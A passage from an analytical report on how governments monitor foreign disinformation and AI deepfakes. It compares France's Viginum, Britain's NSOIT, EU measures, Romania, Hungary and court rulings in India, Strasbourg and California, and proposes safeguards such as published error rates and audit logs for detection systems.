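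Other bodies handle the remaining steps. Intelligence services look for proof of who ordered an operation, and the foreign ministry publicly answers hostile claims through an account called French Response. Only a judge can decide whether an operation distorted a vote. In Russia, by contrast, Dialog Regions collects posts, keeps the database of fakes and publishes the rebuttals.

### Pressure to do more

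The meaning of "foreign interference" can shift without a change in the law. In March 2026 Roche included people in the American MAGA movement among those who persistently run interference operations in France. In April he said the movement does rather little of this, because someone with 60 million followers has no need to hide. The second description fits the legal definition better, and it means that Viginum's mandate does not cover some of the most powerful foreign voices in French politics, as long as they speak openly.

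An AI-made video of a fictitious coup in Paris spread in December 2025 and received more than 17 million views. Dhiver presented it as an example of interference for profit, saying that its creator, a young man in Burkina Faso, was advertising his skill at making AI videos. President Macron complained that Meta had at first refused to take it down. A false report of a coup could certainly cause panic, but it is hard to see an advertisement as a threat to the nation's fundamental interests, and labelling it as AI-made would have told viewers what they needed to know.

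In mid-2025 the French interior minister, Bruno Retailleau, had officials work on a "Viginum" for his own ministry, according to Intelligence Online's *La création avortée d'un Viginum du ministère de l'intérieur sous Bruno Retailleau* (2026). The unit was never created, and Retailleau is now a presidential candidate. A monitoring unit inside the ministry that runs the police would have been much more worrying than one that studies foreign networks, especially if it had not kept Viginum's restriction to foreign actors.

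Paquette (2026), in *Ingérences étrangères*, reported that the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had decided to give Viginum more resources before the presidential election. Roche also wants to extend a 2018 law, which lets a judge act quickly against false claims during national campaigns, to local elections. The evidence for a larger system is mixed. At the April hearing, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement national quoted a Viginum report estimating that false information takes up only 0.16% of the time people in France spend on media. In August 2026, RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) found that very few people had directly seen pro-Russian fakes about three politicians, Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal, despite wide media coverage. In such cases, a public warning can expose many more people to a fake than its makers reached.

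Viginum's head, Brillant, planned to leave in the autumn of 2026, seven months before the presidential election, to start a counter-interference agency with the advertising group Havas, according to Boursorama's *A sept mois de la présidentielle, départ du patron de la lutte* (2026). An official who knows the state's methods may now sell similar services to companies. This is legal in many circumstances, but it makes the independence of the oversight committee more important.

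### Britain's monitoring team

The British government set up a Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the unit looked for false claims about the virus and vaccines and reported some posts to platforms. In October 2023 the government renamed it the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT). It has no removal powers, and no law defines its task the way the French decree defines Viginum's.

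In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published records that people had obtained by requesting their own data from the government. The records showed that the unit and other government teams had logged comments by critics of pandemic policy, including the Conservative MP David Davis, the journalist Peter Hitchens and the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan. Later reports added an epidemiologist who had questioned the case for vaccinating all children. These critics were British people taking part in a domestic debate, and some of their doubts were reasonable.

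The government replied that the unit had tracked narratives and trends in public material, not individuals, and that it never referred posts by journalists or politicians to platforms. A log entry is much less serious than a deletion, and the records did not prove that platforms had removed these people's posts at the unit's request. The distinction between narratives and individuals is less convincing, because if officials store a named person's comments as examples of a narrative, they hold a record of that person's political views.

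The new name did not end the dispute. In August 2024 rioters attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers after a false rumour spread that the killer of three girls in Southport was a Muslim asylum seeker. Officials had good reason to act quickly against posts inciting violence. But emails the US House Judiciary Committee published in 2025 show that NSOIT also wrote to TikTok about "concerning narratives" that the police were treating white and minority protesters differently. That claim of "two-tier" policing may be wrong or unfair, but it is a political opinion about a public service. The government said platforms decide for themselves how to handle legal content.

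NSOIT could also use its tools for purposes other than countering foreign threats. The government paid the AI company Faculty £2.3 million for software that analyses social media for signs of disinformation. An official summary said the tool had a national-security focus but that officials could redirect it to any priority. In 2024 a parliamentary committee criticised the team's lack of transparency and called for an annual independent review.

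The same five questions that exposed the differences between Russia, China and the EU also separate the French and British teams.

| Question | Viginum | NSOIT |
|---|---|---|
| What does it scan? | Public posts on platforms of any size, with no private messages | Public posts, partly through contractors, under no published decree that limits collection |
| How does it define its target? | Four legal criteria, including a foreign actor and artificial spread | Disinformation that threatens national security or public safety, which has included domestic opinion |
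| What follows a flag? | A public report, a warning to candidates or a referral to a platform | A report to officials or a referral to a platform, usually unpublished |
| Who can appeal, and to whom? | Users can appeal to the platform, complain to the CNIL or go to court | Users can appeal to the platform, complain to the data regulator or go to court, if they learn of the referral |
| Who is exempt? | French actors, including parties and the government, and foreigners who campaign openly | Politicians and journalists, according to the government, but only from referrals |

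France's exemption for domestic actors protects speech, but it also means that Viginum will not pursue a French party for running its own bots. Its mandate also does not cover French operations abroad. In 2020 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts in Africa that it linked to people associated with the French military.

Neither team can fine anyone or order a deletion, so both are far milder than the Russian system. The important difference between them is that French citizens can read most of Viginum's conclusions, while British citizens have had to rely on data requests and an American congressional committee for information about their team.

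### The Dutch media in the EU's database

The EU's diplomatic service has run EUvsDisinfo since 2015. Its small team collects examples of pro-Kremlin disinformation and publishes a rebuttal of each, originally with the help of volunteers in many countries. Its database records each message and the outlet that carried it, and does not depend on software that detects AI.

By early 2018 the database contained articles from three Dutch outlets: the regional newspaper *De Gelderlander* and the websites GeenStijl and The Post Online. A contributor had matched the articles, which were about Ukraine, to pro-Kremlin claims, partly because of a poor translation. A newspaper that quotes someone's doubtful opinion accurately reports that the person holds it, so it is also a mistake for an official list to call the article disinformation.

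The three outlets began legal action. In March the EU removed the entries, and the outlets dropped the case. The Dutch parliament had meanwhile passed a motion asking its government to press for the closure of EUvsDisinfo. The site stayed open, and now states that a listing does not necessarily mean that an outlet has links to the Kremlin or intended to deceive.

The correction took weeks, which is quick compared with most court cases, and readers could see the articles throughout. But it took lawyers and a parliament, and an individual blogger might not have been able to enlist either. The mistake also shows why Viginum's criterion of artificial spread is valuable, because the Dutch articles contained messages that resembled Russian ones, but nobody had shown that a covert network was spreading them.

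### The ban on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU's member states banned the broadcasting of several RT channels and Sputnik on television, websites, apps and video platforms across the EU. The ban was part of the economic sanctions against Russia, so the Council, where national ministers meet, adopted it without a decision by a court or media regulator.

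RT France sued, and in July 2022 the EU's General Court upheld the ban. The judges did not need to check every programme, because they found that the Russian leadership permanently controlled RT France, directly or indirectly, and that its coverage had supported the invasion. They noted that international human rights law requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. They also found that the urgency of the situation excused the Council from hearing RT before it acted.

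The judges then asked whether the restriction on free expression was proportionate. They pointed out that it was temporary, that the Council could reverse it, and that RT's staff could still do research and interviews in the EU. The Council repeatedly renewed the ban, which weakens the argument that it was temporary, although the reason for the ban also continued.

The case for the ban is that RT was an arm of a government at war, and that Russian officials had compared it to a military asset. Viewers could also find the Kremlin's statements elsewhere. But the ban removed true reports along with false ones, and it prevented European adults from judging a foreign channel for themselves. A notice of who owned the channel would have been less restrictive, though perhaps less effective. In May 2024 the EU banned four more outlets, and Russia responded by blocking 81 European ones. The outlets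 that the EU banned could challenge their bans before independent judges, as RT France did, so the EU's and Russia's decisions are not equivalent, but the EU's ban gave Moscow a pretext.

The EU kept its focus on foreign actors in this case. It banned named broadcasters that belonged to or served a foreign state, but did not forbid European citizens from expressing the same opinions in their own words.

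### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had placed far behind, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified summaries from the intelligence services, and on 6 December the court annulled the entire election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off.

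The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the election campaign, a single supporter who paid TikTok users $381,000 in a month, and more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The agencies thought the methods resembled those of a state and compared them with Russian operations elsewhere. They did not publish proof that Russia had directed this operation.

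The court based its ruling on undeclared funding, unequal treatment of candidates and the opaque use of digital technology and AI, rather than on a particular deepfake. Nobody had shown that fraudsters changed the count, and the voters were Romanians who had cast genuine votes. Neither a detector nor an intelligence report can easily establish whether the campaign deceived enough of them to change the result.

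Some later evidence weakened the original account. Journalists reported that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him. According to the US House Judiciary Committee, TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. The case against Georgescu grew stronger in September 2025, when prosecutors charged him over an alleged plot against the constitutional order and described a wider Russian operation. He denies wrongdoing.

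The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. It said judges need to establish exactly what the violations were and how they affected the result. Romania's court had published very little that met this standard. Electoral authorities then barred Georgescu from the repeat election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

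If the intelligence was right, the state discovered a serious attack too late to stop it with a label or a takedown. If it was wrong or incomplete, judges cancelled millions of lawful votes because of a finding that voters could not check. Annulment is the most extreme consequence of a foreign-interference finding in any of these cases. Roche told French deputies that his main concern is to keep foreign actors from pushing a judge to annul a presidential election.

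### Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office

Under Viktor Orbán's government, a Hungarian law of December 2023 created the Sovereignty Protection Office, which began work on 1 February 2024. Its stated aim was to protect the country from foreign political interference. It could demand information from organisations and publish accusations against them, but it could not fine them. In 2024 it investigated the anti-corruption group Transparency International Hungary and the investigative news site Átlátszó.

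Both received some money from abroad, as many independent organisations did in a country where the government dominated advertising and much of the media. The office treated foreign funding as a sign of foreign control and did not need evidence of fake accounts, automated posting or a false claim. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) says that the government created the office to target independent journalists, civil society organisations and academics with foreign funding.

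In May 2025 the governing party proposed a law that would have let the government list organisations that the office considered a threat to sovereignty. Listed organisations could have faced fines of 25 times any foreign money they accepted without permission. The office already had files on organisations it had publicly accused, so the law would have made it easy to punish them. After large protests the government postponed the bill, and it never passed.

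The Tisza party promised to abolish the office and came to power in 2026. Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026) reports that parliament removed the office from the constitution on 15 June, then voted on 30 June to abolish it, by 135 votes to 44 with six abstentions. The justice ministry received the office's assets but not its functions. According to Népszava's *Döntött a parlament, megszűnik a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal* (2026), the new law describes the office's real purpose as putting political pressure on citizens, organisations and the press.

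Hungary promulgated the law abolishing its Sovereignty Protection Office the night after the vote (Windisch, 2026, *Délelőtt megszavazták, éjjel kihirdették*). The law took effect 15 days later, in mid-July. The European Commission, which had sued Hungary over the office, regarded its removal as an important step towards restoring the rule of law (Gazda, 2026, *Az Európai Bizottságnak bejön, hogy a Magyar-kormány kinyírta a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatalt*).

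Hungary was still democratic enough for voters to end the office and correct the abuse. But the office had operated for almost two and a half years by then, and the EU's legal action had not stopped it. The word "foreign" did little to protect domestic critics because the government had chosen a test they were likely to fail.

### The European Democracy Shield

The European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield in November 2025 as a plan to protect elections, media and public debate. Its main new body is the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which brings together EU institutions and national governments to share warnings and expertise about foreign manipulation. Governments take part voluntarily. The plan also includes a platform for researchers and civil society groups, and support for a European network of fact-checkers.

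At a European Parliament hearing the previous February, Brillant had proposed something similar, a "centre of excellence" to coordinate governments' work, according to Agence Europe's *VIGINUM recommends creation of European ‘centre of excellence’*. That month Viginum had published a report on the manipulation of algorithms and influencers that drew lessons from Romania.

Investigators remain under national control, and the Centre does not do detection for them. Roche told French deputies in March 2026 that there is no European Viginum and will not be one. The European level helps investigators use the same concepts, exchange information and assist one another. French analysts already exchange technical markers, such as signs that reveal a known network, with colleagues in Romania, Moldova, Germany and Sweden. The EU's diplomatic service has also run a Rapid Alert System since 2019, through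 which governments can share warnings.

Under the plan, researchers come closest to providing a common monitoring capacity. The Commission wants the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and academics that it funds, to monitor the online environment during elections and crises. Its members can publish findings but cannot order anything, and an official cannot simply tell them what to conclude. But they depend on Commission funding, and at the April hearing the Rassemblement national deputy asked whether fact-checkers paid by the Commission could be independent. The deputy also suggested that the Shield might protect technocrats from voters.

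That criticism would be stronger if the Commission ran the investigations. National control has the advantage that one government cannot impose its definition of interference on the others. Until July 2026, the managers of a common European database that accepted every government's findings would have had to decide how to handle accusations from Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office.

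## Courts and the state's claim to decide what is true

Hungary's voters removed an office that had accused independent journalists of serving foreign interests, but people whose posts a government deletes usually cannot wait for an election and have to go to court. Judges in India, in California and at the European Court of Human Rights have ruled against measures aimed at false statements. None of these cases involved an AI detector, so they do not settle what a state may do with a finding that AI made a file.

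### When a state may restrict speech

The main global rule on restricting speech is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that more than 170 countries have joined. It allows a state to restrict speech on three conditions. The law must be clear enough for people to know in advance what it forbids. The restriction must serve one of the listed aims, which are protecting other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, and public health or morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so a government has to use the mildest measure that would achieve its aim. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a similar test, with a somewhat longer list of aims.

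The covenant does not include protecting the truth among its grounds for restricting expression. In the hypothetical case of the governor and the reservoir, a government could argue that a false report of contaminated water endangers public order. It would still have to show why it needed to delete the clip when publishing the laboratory's test results might have reassured the town just as well.

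In March 2017 the free-expression monitors of the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights applied this test to false news in their *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and "Fake News", Disinformation and Propaganda*. They concluded that general bans on "false news" or "non-objective information" break international law and that states should abolish them. Such terms are too vague to tell people what they may not write, and the right to impart information is not limited to "correct" statements. According to Fox News, David Kaye, then the UN's monitor, warned that efforts against fake news could lead to censorship and "the suppression of critical thinking".

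The monitors accepted civil liability for defamation if defendants get a full chance to prove that what they wrote was true, and they wanted officials to stop spreading statements they know or should know are false. They also rejected any government-imposed content filter that users cannot control, whatever it filters out. That would rule out a compulsory system that deletes every post a detector flags. But the declaration does not bind governments, and many have since passed false-news laws.

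### India's fact-check unit

In India, platforms are not liable for what their users post as long as they follow the government's rules. On 6 April 2023 the government added a rule about posts on the "business of the Central Government". If an official fact-check unit identified such a post as "fake or false or misleading", platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host it. The unit could not delete posts itself, but a platform that ignored its finding risked liability for the post.

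The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and an association of magazines challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. The government replied that misinformation was spreading online and that citizens were entitled to correct information. It promised not to set up the unit while the court considered the case.

On 31 January 2024 the two judges disagreed on every point. Justice G.S. Patel thought the rule made the government the judge of claims about itself. Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023* quotes his view that "misleading" is "entirely subjective". He added that platforms afraid of losing their protection would remove posts whose legality was uncertain.

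Justice Neela Gokhale found the challenge premature because it rested on fears of abuse that had not yet happened. She read "fake", "false" and "misleading" in their ordinary senses and pointed out that a platform could add a disclaimer instead of deleting a post. Users could also complain to the platform and then to an appeals body. Her reading would have made the rule much milder, but platforms might well have deleted posts anyway to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

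The case went to a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, who refused in March to keep the unit on hold while he considered it. The government set up the unit on 20 March, a month before voting began in a general election. The Supreme Court suspended it the next day, according to Chandurkar's opinion in *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India* (2024), so the unit never used its new power.

Chandurkar sided with Patel on 20 September 2024. The court's final order of 26 September, also titled *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024), lists his conclusions that the rule violated the constitutional rights to free speech, to equality and to carry on a business, and that it went beyond the law that authorised it. He also found that the rule was disproportionate, that it would have a chilling effect on platforms, and that the government could not save it by promising to apply it narrowly. Gokhale, who had upheld the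 rule, was one of the two judges who had to issue the order striking it down.

Chandurkar's reasoning on free speech is the most relevant to a ministry of truth. India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, such as public order and defamation, and falsehood is not one of them. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reports that he found no additional "right to the truth" that would make the government responsible for ensuring that citizens get only information its unit has approved.

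He also found the key phrase vague. Verdictum quotes him as saying that the word "or" between "fake", "false" and "misleading" meant that any one of them was enough, and that none was defined. An accurate post could therefore break the rule if officials thought it gave the wrong impression. An older part of the rule covered people who "knowingly and intentionally" spread misinformation, but Chandurkar concluded that those words did not apply to posts about the government, so a person could break the rule without lying.

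The ruling therefore supports the censorship argument's premises that the authority defines what counts as fake and that officials gain from some of its verdicts. It gives less support to the premise that people cannot appeal. Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, notes that Patel objected to the lack of a hearing or a reasoned decision, but that Chandurkar did not rule on this because Gokhale had expressed no opinion on it.

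The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case before three judges and refused to revive the rule in the meantime. Chief Justice Surya Kant said false content could be dangerous, but any system for regulating it would need clearly defined safeguards. The petitioners asked who would decide what was fake. According to The Wire, the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake". That answer gives platforms and comedians no definition they could apply in advance, though it may be true of crude forgeries.

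### Two judgments from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights considered a case about a forged newspaper long before deepfakes existed. Shortly before Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, a fake special issue of the parliament's newspaper reported that President Leonid Kuchma, who was standing for re-election, had died. Sergey Salov, a lawyer in Donetsk who represented a rival candidate, passed on a few copies. A Ukrainian court convicted him of interfering with citizens' right to vote and gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence. He also lost his licence to practise law.

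In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the Ukrainian government argued that Salov's conviction protected voters from false information. The judges accepted that giving voters true information during an election was a legitimate aim, which is more than Chandurkar later accepted in India. But they found the conviction unnecessary because Salov had not written the story and had doubts about it, the Ukrainian courts had not proved that he was trying to deceive anybody, and only a few people had seen his copies. They held that the Convention protects people who discuss or pass on information even if they strongly suspect that it is untrue.

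The decision limits what the state may do after it correctly identifies content as fake. It does not rule out punishing the forger, or someone who deliberately uses a forgery to mislead voters.

Twenty years later, in *Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia*, the Court considered Russia's laws against false news and against "discrediting" the army. The case combined 162 applications from 178 individuals and two media organisations, the newspaper Novaya Gazeta and the television channel Dozhd. Russia had presented the laws as protection for its armed forces and national security, but *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2025), the Court's summary of its ruling of 11 February, describes a coordinated effort to suppress dissent. Russian courts had in effect made it a crime to contradict the official account of the invasion.

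The judges ruled unanimously against the Russian government. Blackstone Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, reports that they found no legitimate aim behind the punishments, so they did not need to weigh competing interests. The Court also condemned unjustified searches of journalists' homes and the authorities' use of metal cages to hold defendants during hearings.

This ruling is the best judicial evidence that the whole argument can hold in a real country. Russian officials decided what was true, courts punished people who contradicted them, and those people could appeal only to the same courts. But the Court did not need to examine Dialog Regions or any monitoring software to reach its conclusion. That fits the objection that Russia's censorship has depended mainly on laws and courts.

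### California's law on election deepfakes

The American case comes closest to deepfake detection. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed AB 2839, a law against deceptive election media. The law covered audio and video that had been intentionally created or altered by digital means, that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, and that were likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. Satire was lawful only with a prominent label.

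California argued that the law targeted only fake records of events, and that these resemble fraud and defamation, which American law has long allowed states to restrict. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the law. Judge John Mendez suspended most of it 15 days later, a month before the presidential election, whereas Salov waited almost six years for his judgment.

In August 2025, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California made the ruling permanent in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He agreed that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state had a compelling interest in regulating them. But he found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary, given that people harmed by a fake can already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes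 that flattered one. This bears on the premise that officials gain from suppression, because legislators are candidates too and had written a law against the kind of fake that could lose them votes.

Mendez also found that the law was too vague and that it let almost anybody who received a fake sue, not only the person it showed. The state's lawyer would not take a position on whether the Harris parody broke the law. A compulsory label "would kill the joke", Mendez wrote, and in many cases it would have filled the whole screen.

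Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. One would cover only lies about checkable facts, such as the date or place of voting. Another would let only the harmed candidate sue. These are useful models because a court can check a polling date without deciding whose politics are misleading.

Judge Mendez's confidence in rebuttal as an alternative is less convincing. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too fast for a government to counter them. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' expert, who cited X's Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok. But X was challenging a companion law, AB 2655. Also, neither tool reliably reaches everyone who has seen a fake two days before a vote.

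AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck it down as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The state appealed in September 2025. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes a March 2026 brief defending the ruling on AB 2655. The lawyers argue that AB 2655 conflicts with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

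### If the state only finds that AI made the file

A government could respond to these rulings by having its agency announce only that a file is synthetic, not that it is false. Whether a file is synthetic is a technical question with a definite answer, at least for a wholly generated video. Many of the objections would be weaker under such a rule, because "made by AI" is easier to define than "misleading" and does not depend on whether the video helps or hurts the government. An article in Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for constitutional scholars, criticized the Bombay ruling for considering only the government's power to call information fake, false or misleading. A rule about synthetic content could fall outside the court's reasoning entirely.

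The government's use of the finding would matter most. An agency that publishes the finding but leaves the post online probably restricts nobody's speech. India's government already does this through its Press Information Bureau, which has published fact-checks since 2019. The Bombay judges objected to a rule that gave such verdicts legal force against platforms. An American court would probably also let an agency publish its findings, provided officials did not threaten platforms that ignored them. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf.

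Court rulings on compulsory labels are harder to predict. In the United States, Mendez applied the strictest test to a law that made satirists label their work, and other creators required to add "made by AI" to a political video could object on the same grounds. American courts are more likely to uphold a law requiring AI companies to mark their tools' output, because they are usually more lenient about factual disclosures from businesses. The EU's rules would probably survive a challenge under the European Convention, since they exempt private individuals and let satirists put the notice where it does not spoil the work.

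Deletion and punishment would be much harder to defend in court. The newspaper in Salov's case really was a forgery, so a perfect detector would have flagged it, and his conviction still violated his rights. Anyone who innocently forwards a deepfake has at least as good a case. A judge who asks whether deletion is necessary should also ask how often the detector is wrong. In the earlier example, with a 1% base rate, an automatic deletion rule would remove more than two genuine posts for every synthetic one. Few courts could call that proportionate if they saw the figures, but a government that hides how many deleted posts were genuine might persuade a judge by citing the detector's 98% accuracy on genuine posts.

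### When a ruling does not stop the state

India's government can also get posts removed through Section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, under which a platform loses its legal protection if it fails to remove material after officials notify it that the material is being used for an unlawful act. Officials can send these notices without claiming that a post is false, and since 2024 agencies have sent them through a government portal called Sahyog. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports that platforms such as Meta and X are increasingly restricting posts by journalists, activists and political parties after these notices, and that users have little legal recourse. In February 2026 the government also cut the time platforms have to obey an official order from 36 hours to three, in amendments that made labels on synthetic content compulsory.

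Kamra has also challenged the portal. The Karnataka High Court upheld it in September 2025, dismissing a challenge from X, but the Supreme Court has yet to rule. Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court paused the challenges in two high courts in August, after the government asked to move them to the Supreme Court. In September the Bombay High Court postponed Kamra's case indefinitely, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026).

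In October, an Indian high court held that natural justice requires notifying people when the government has had their posts removed. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) explains that the government's rules do not require this. Without notice, a right to appeal is almost useless, because users may never learn that an official was behind the removal.

State governments can also try again. In March 2025 Karnataka drafted a bill against misinformation and fake news. *Weaponizing Vagueness* (Jawed, 2025) criticises its vague definitions and disproportionate penalties, much the same faults that the Bombay judges had found six months before the bill. The California ruling is limited in a different way, because Mendez stopped the state from enforcing AB 2839 only against the people who had sued. The state could in theory use the law against somebody else, although it would probably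 lose.

All of these remedies depend on a government that obeys its courts. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, and in June Russia passed a law against carrying out any Strasbourg judgment that became final after 15 March. The *Novaya Gazeta* judgment became final in May 2025, so Russian law does not require anyone to reverse a conviction or unblock a website because of it. The Court can judge only what Russia did before 16 September 2022, when the Convention stopped applying there, so a journalist whom Russia prosecutes for a post written after that date cannot take the case to Strasbourg.

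China signed the UN covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, and no regional court in Asia hears human rights complaints. A user in China can sue a platform, as Tang did, but cannot ask a foreign judge whether the CAC's definition of a rumour is lawful.

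## Safeguards in the design and oversight of detection systems

Courts usually deal with a detection system after it has done harm, but lawmakers can build limits into it from the start. Nine safeguards would each weaken part of the censorship argument, for example by reducing how much officials see or giving people an independent appeal. Few governments have tried them on deepfake detectors, so some of the evidence comes from surveillance law and audits of other software.

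### Limits on what officials can search for and decide

One safeguard is for the agency to test only the files that people send it. Under Article 51-3 of Taiwan's Civil Servants Election and Recall Act, for example, a candidate who finds a suspected deepfake of themselves online or on air can pay the police to examine it. If the police confirm it is a deepfake, the candidate sends the results to the platform, which has two days to restrict or remove the clip. A platform that does nothing risks a fine of up to NT$10 million (about $300,000).

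Fact-checkers can also have footage checked for AI generation without a government choosing the footage or announcing the result. VERA Files' *Video, photos of protesters calling for Escudero’s resignation are AI-generated* explains that the Philippine outlet sent footage of supposed protests to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, part of an Indian alliance against misinformation. The unit pointed out that hands and faces in the video kept changing shape.

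The drawback is that a forgery goes untested until somebody notices it, and may then have to wait in a queue. OECD's *Concerns Over AI Deepfake Detection Capacity Ahead of Taiwan Elections* (2026) summarises a lawmaker's complaint that Taiwan kept its forensic tools at the centre and left local police unequipped for a surge in cases. Officials can also bypass the request procedure. According to Central News Agency's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026), every district prosecutors' office had to set up a centre for major disinformation, and prosecutors may themselves ask platforms to remove material. Chew (2026) reported in *Tackling doubt and distrust* that by 16 November police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and passed on 145 of them, involving 193 suspects, for further investigation. These cases included smears, invented polls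 and rumours of election fraud, which need not involve AI.

Limiting the agency's mandate to whether a file is synthetic would keep it out of such disputes. It could answer "AI-generated", "no sign of AI" or "inconclusive", and say which part of the file it means. Taiwan's Article 51-3 comes fairly close, because it covers only the use of technology to make a person appear to say or do something they did not, convincingly enough to deceive others. The police have to judge whether viewers would believe the clip, but not whether it describes the candidate's policies or record accurately.

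Detection systems have to allow an "inconclusive" result, as a 2023 case in Taiwan shows. The vice premier, Cheng Wen-tsan, denied being the man in a video of a couple entering a hotel room. The police ran two commercial detectors. One found no sign of a deepfake, because of the video's poor resolution, and the other gave a 65% probability that it was one, so the police reached no verdict. *Deepfakes pose risk for the election*, an opinion article in the Taipei Times, treats this as a worrying failure of the technology. Reaching no verdict was also correct on that evidence, and an agency under pressure to clear a senior politician might have quoted only the 65%.

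A narrow mandate does not stop other officials from making broader claims. Another article of Taiwan's election law punishes people who spread false statements to influence an election with up to five years in prison, or seven if they use a deepfake, although a court has to convict them. Politicians can also bypass the agency by speaking to reporters. On 21 October 2026, four days after riots in France, President Macron said that AI-generated images had shown scenes that never took place (Boero, 2026, *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*). Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, points out that he did not identify the images. Some fakes had circulated, but so had a great deal of genuine footage of violence. Popular AI proposes that officials who make such claims should name the clip, give a method that others can repeat and publish a correction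 if they are wrong. This rule is sensible and would place little burden on honest officials.

The body that detects should also have no power to order removal. Otherwise the same officials can make a mistake, enforce it and then defend it. Britain's elections regulator, the Electoral Commission, tried a partial separation in a pilot from April to June 2026. It used software to search online content for deepfakes of candidates or false information about voting, and a human analyst had to review every potential deepfake before the Commission acted. The Commission could alert the police or ask a platform to remove a clip, but could not order its removal. *Fighting the Fakes* (Eichler, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, as saying that its role was "not to police platforms".

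In January 2026, before the pilot began, the regulator was already asking the government for legally enforceable takedown powers, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). This is understandable, since platforms can ignore its requests. But if Parliament agreed, it would weaken the separation, because one body would search for clips, judge them and order their removal. Parliament could instead let the regulator apply to a judge, who would see the evidence before making an order. Even then, a platform might treat an informal request as an order, so the regulator would need to publish its requests too.

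### Making mistakes visible

Each finding should identify the clip, the software version, the score and the threshold, along with the rate at which the software wrongly flags genuine recordings of the same kind, such as grainy phone footage. The Electoral Commission promised to share its findings after the May elections but did not mention error rates in its announcement. An agency can also get a low error rate by testing its software on easy files, so someone outside the agency should do the testing.

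WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that specialises in video evidence, has developed the most detailed proposal for judging detectors by how they perform in real conditions, including whether journalists can understand and obtain them. *TRIED* (Anlen and Wojciak, 2025) sets out this benchmark. Its evidence comes from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists and human-rights defenders to forensic experts. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that these experts reached no reliable result in 36% of cases, because of problems such as poor files or training data that did not represent the people shown. WITNESS (2025) asked NIST to build this kind of evaluation into its standards for detectors.

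The number of genuine files in a test matters as much as their variety. If a detector wrongly flags none of 300 genuine recordings, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%, because a detector with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. In general, n genuine files without an error support a claim that the rate is below roughly 3/n. An agency that wants to claim fewer than one false alarm per thousand genuine recordings therefore needs about 3,000 of them without an error in each language. This is expensive for small languages, so vendors are unlikely to do it unless the law forbids the state to use a detector in any language in which it has not been independently tested. Test results also go out of date. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025), a review of the WITNESS cases, warns that long, highly realistic videos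 are outpacing detection.

Auditors need logs to check how officials use a detector, because tests measure only its general performance. A log should record each search, score and decision, along with the name of the person who made it. It should also include the scores of some posts that passed, so that an auditor could discover if officials had set a higher threshold for state television. To guard against tampering, each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes will no longer match if someone later deletes an entry. Taiwan's law requires platforms to keep a disputed clip and the related user records for six months, or longer if there is a lawsuit.

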